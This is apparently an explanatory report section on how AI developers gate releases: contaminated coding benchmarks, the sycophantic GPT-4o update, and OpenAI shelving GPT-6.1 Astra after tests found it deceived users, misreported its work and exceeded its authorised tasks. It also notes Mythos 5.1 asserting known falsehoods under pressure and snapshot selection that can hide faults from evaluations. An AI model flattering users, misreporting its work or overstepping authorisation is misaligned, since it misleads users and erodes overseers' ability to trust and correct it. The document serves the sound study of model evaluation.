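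The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI examined, which were ones its model often failed. OpenAI found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved everything except those tasks would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

If a test rejects correct solutions from every model equally, it lowers all the scores without changing their order. The order changes when some models' training data included the hidden requirements. OpenAI found that all the frontier models it probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, so their training data must have included those tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 points of its score, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months.

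A candidate that solves 10 fewer sound tasks than the incumbent but 30 more faulty ones will score 4 points higher. If a team checks its proxies against archived scores like these, a proxy that partly measures familiarity with public code may look excellent.

OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some tasks have tests that cover too little, so incomplete fixes can pass. Human reviewers marked this as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, while a review by AI agents under human supervision put the figure at 4.1%. A team that audits only the tasks its model fails will tend to miss such faults, so it should also check a sample of successes, especially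 any that gave the winning candidate its lead.

### A live trial that favoured the wrong update

A live trial measures what users do, which is closer to most developers' targets than a coding benchmark score is. But it can still miss the part of the target that matters, as happened with the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI ran four kinds of check before releasing that update.

| Check | What it covered | What it showed |
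|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm caused by malicious users, and topics such as suicide and health | Did not track sycophancy |
| Expert testing | How the model felt to experienced model designers | Concerns about tone and style, and a sense among some that it was slightly off |
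| Small live trial | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

Among these checks, the safety evaluations could stop a release, but OpenAI used its tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time without making it an explicit part of the hands-on testing. The only evidence against the update was therefore a few testers' impressions, and OpenAI released it because its numbers were good.

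The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, which was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. An archive of short trials would have the same weakness. If the recorded target had been which model users preferred in a brief trial, thumbs-up clicks would probably have looked like a good proxy.

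OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases based on imperfect measurements or testers' judgments, even when a live trial looks good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, planned an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback, and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing.

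Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, considered OpenAI's biggest mistake to be trusting automated evaluations and live trials over its expert testers. The testers were right in this case, but OpenAI does not report how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. A team can check this for its own testers by recording their verdicts before each release and adding them to the archive as another proxy. If the updates they doubt often turn out badly, the team has good reason to let the testers stop a release.

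### A release stopped by alignment tests

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI made the opposite decision and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) describes internal tests in which the model deceived users more than its predecessor did. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking.

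The model had improved in other ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it was less likely to give up when a task became hard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the press that anything related to safety and alignment involves a trade-off, but that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work. In effect, gains elsewhere could not make up for failing these two requirements.

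The GPT-4o tests looked good because none of them measured the fault. With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI tested directly for the behaviour it was worried about. This is consistent with the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update, although the reports do not connect the two decisions. The reports also give no scores or thresholds, so outsiders cannot judge how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short or whether a slightly better model would have passed.

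When a team shelves a model version, nobody learns how it would have behaved with the public. A team that checks a proxy only against released models will therefore see the versions it wrongly accepted but not the ones it wrongly rejected.

According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and train it further with reinforcement learning. If the tests the model failed guide that training, the next release decision will need different tests that were not used in training.

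### Choosing among training snapshots

A training run produces many saved checkpoints, or snapshots, and a developer can test all of them. According to the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic generally assesses catastrophic risks by evaluating several snapshots during training. The company then bases its final judgment on the release candidate's abilities and the trend leading up to it. Unless otherwise noted, the card's results come from the final snapshot.

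Looking at the trend across snapshots guards against a lucky result. Suppose ten snapshots share a fault that a test detects 90% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that at least one snapshot passes is 65%, so a team that releases the first one to pass will often release a faulty model. If the team looks at all ten results, it will see about nine failures.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's shortform*, criticises a process in which a developer runs the same evaluations on many snapshots and uses the results to guide training. The process seems to have an unstated stopping rule, which is to continue until enough of the tests pass and then release that snapshot. The released model is then certain to pass most of the tests, so passing says little about whether it is aligned. Looking at the trend would not help, because hiding a fault would also raise the scores steadily.

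Outside testers can provide evidence that training has not used, but they have to test the right snapshot. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* argues that after auditors find faults in an early snapshot and the developer fixes them, the auditors should also examine the release candidate, because they may have missed subtler faults if they spent their time on obvious ones. The article also notes that Anthropic's policy required the company only to ask outside experts for feedback, not to get their approval. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, says that outside evaluators test different versions of a model and that their findings contribute to the launch decision.

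Anthropic's risk thresholds do not automatically block a release either. One threshold is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having reached it and released the model with extra safeguards. Such a threshold is a conditional veto, which blocks a release only until the required protections are in place. Anthropic decided that the increase in ability in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too large for general release, and gave access only to a limited set of partners working on cyber defence.

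Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, in September even though its automated audit found slightly more misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5.1 than in Opus 5. The audit found less than in Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 was also less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, more often agreeing to assert claims it knew to be false if it judged them to do little harm. Whether this update counts as a regression depends partly on which older model is the incumbent, so a team that wants to veto regressions has to name the comparison model in advance.

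### One combined score or several vetoes

The simplest way to use many measures is to average them. Suppose a team has two updates and four measures, all on the same scale.

| Measure | Change under update 1 | Change under update 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | +6 | +2 |
| Usefulness | +4 | +2 |
| User preference | +8 | +1 |
| Honesty | −9 | 0 |
| Average | +2.25 | +1.25 |

Update 1 has the higher average. If the team instead refuses any update that lowers honesty by more than 2 points, it chooses update 2. Giving honesty a third of the total weight would also put update 2 ahead, but only narrowly. With those weights, update 1 would win again if it had raised user preference by 20 points. A large enough gain on one measure can always make up for a loss on another when the weights are fixed, and an update trained on user feedback is likely to gain most on user preference.

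Averaging measures reduces noise. If four measures have independent errors of the same size, the error of their average is half as large. Averaging also makes sense when the measures all measure the same thing, as five coding tests might, or when the team would accept a loss on one in return for a gain on another. It suits honesty or safety badly, because few teams would accept a more deceptive model in return for better code.

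Each added veto makes it more likely that a harmless update will be blocked. If ten independent tests each have a 5% chance of wrongly blocking one, the chance that at least one test does so is 40%. Setting each test's false alarm rate at 0.5% lowers that chance to about 5%, but the tests then miss more real harm. A true fall of three standard errors would trigger a test with a 5% false alarm rate 91% of the time, but a test with a 0.5% rate only 66% of the time. A team should therefore use few vetoes and a large test for each.

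The team also has to decide how to handle unclear results. If it vetoes an update only on strong evidence of a decline, a small test will rarely block anything. It can instead require evidence that any decline is no larger than a set margin. With a margin of 2 points, a standard error of 1.5 points and 95% confidence, a model whose true score hasn't changed would pass only 38% of the time. Using nine times as many questions would cut the standard error to 0.5 points and raise the pass rate to 99%.

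The two approaches work well together. The team first removes every candidate that fails a veto, then ranks the rest by a combined score, which it can check against its archive. The archive is less useful for setting the veto limits, because severe failures are too rare to produce a correlation. The team has to base those limits on how much harm it is willing to risk, and should set them before it sees which candidate is ahead. To catch faults that nobody has thought to measure, it can let its expert testers pause a release until someone has investigated their concerns.
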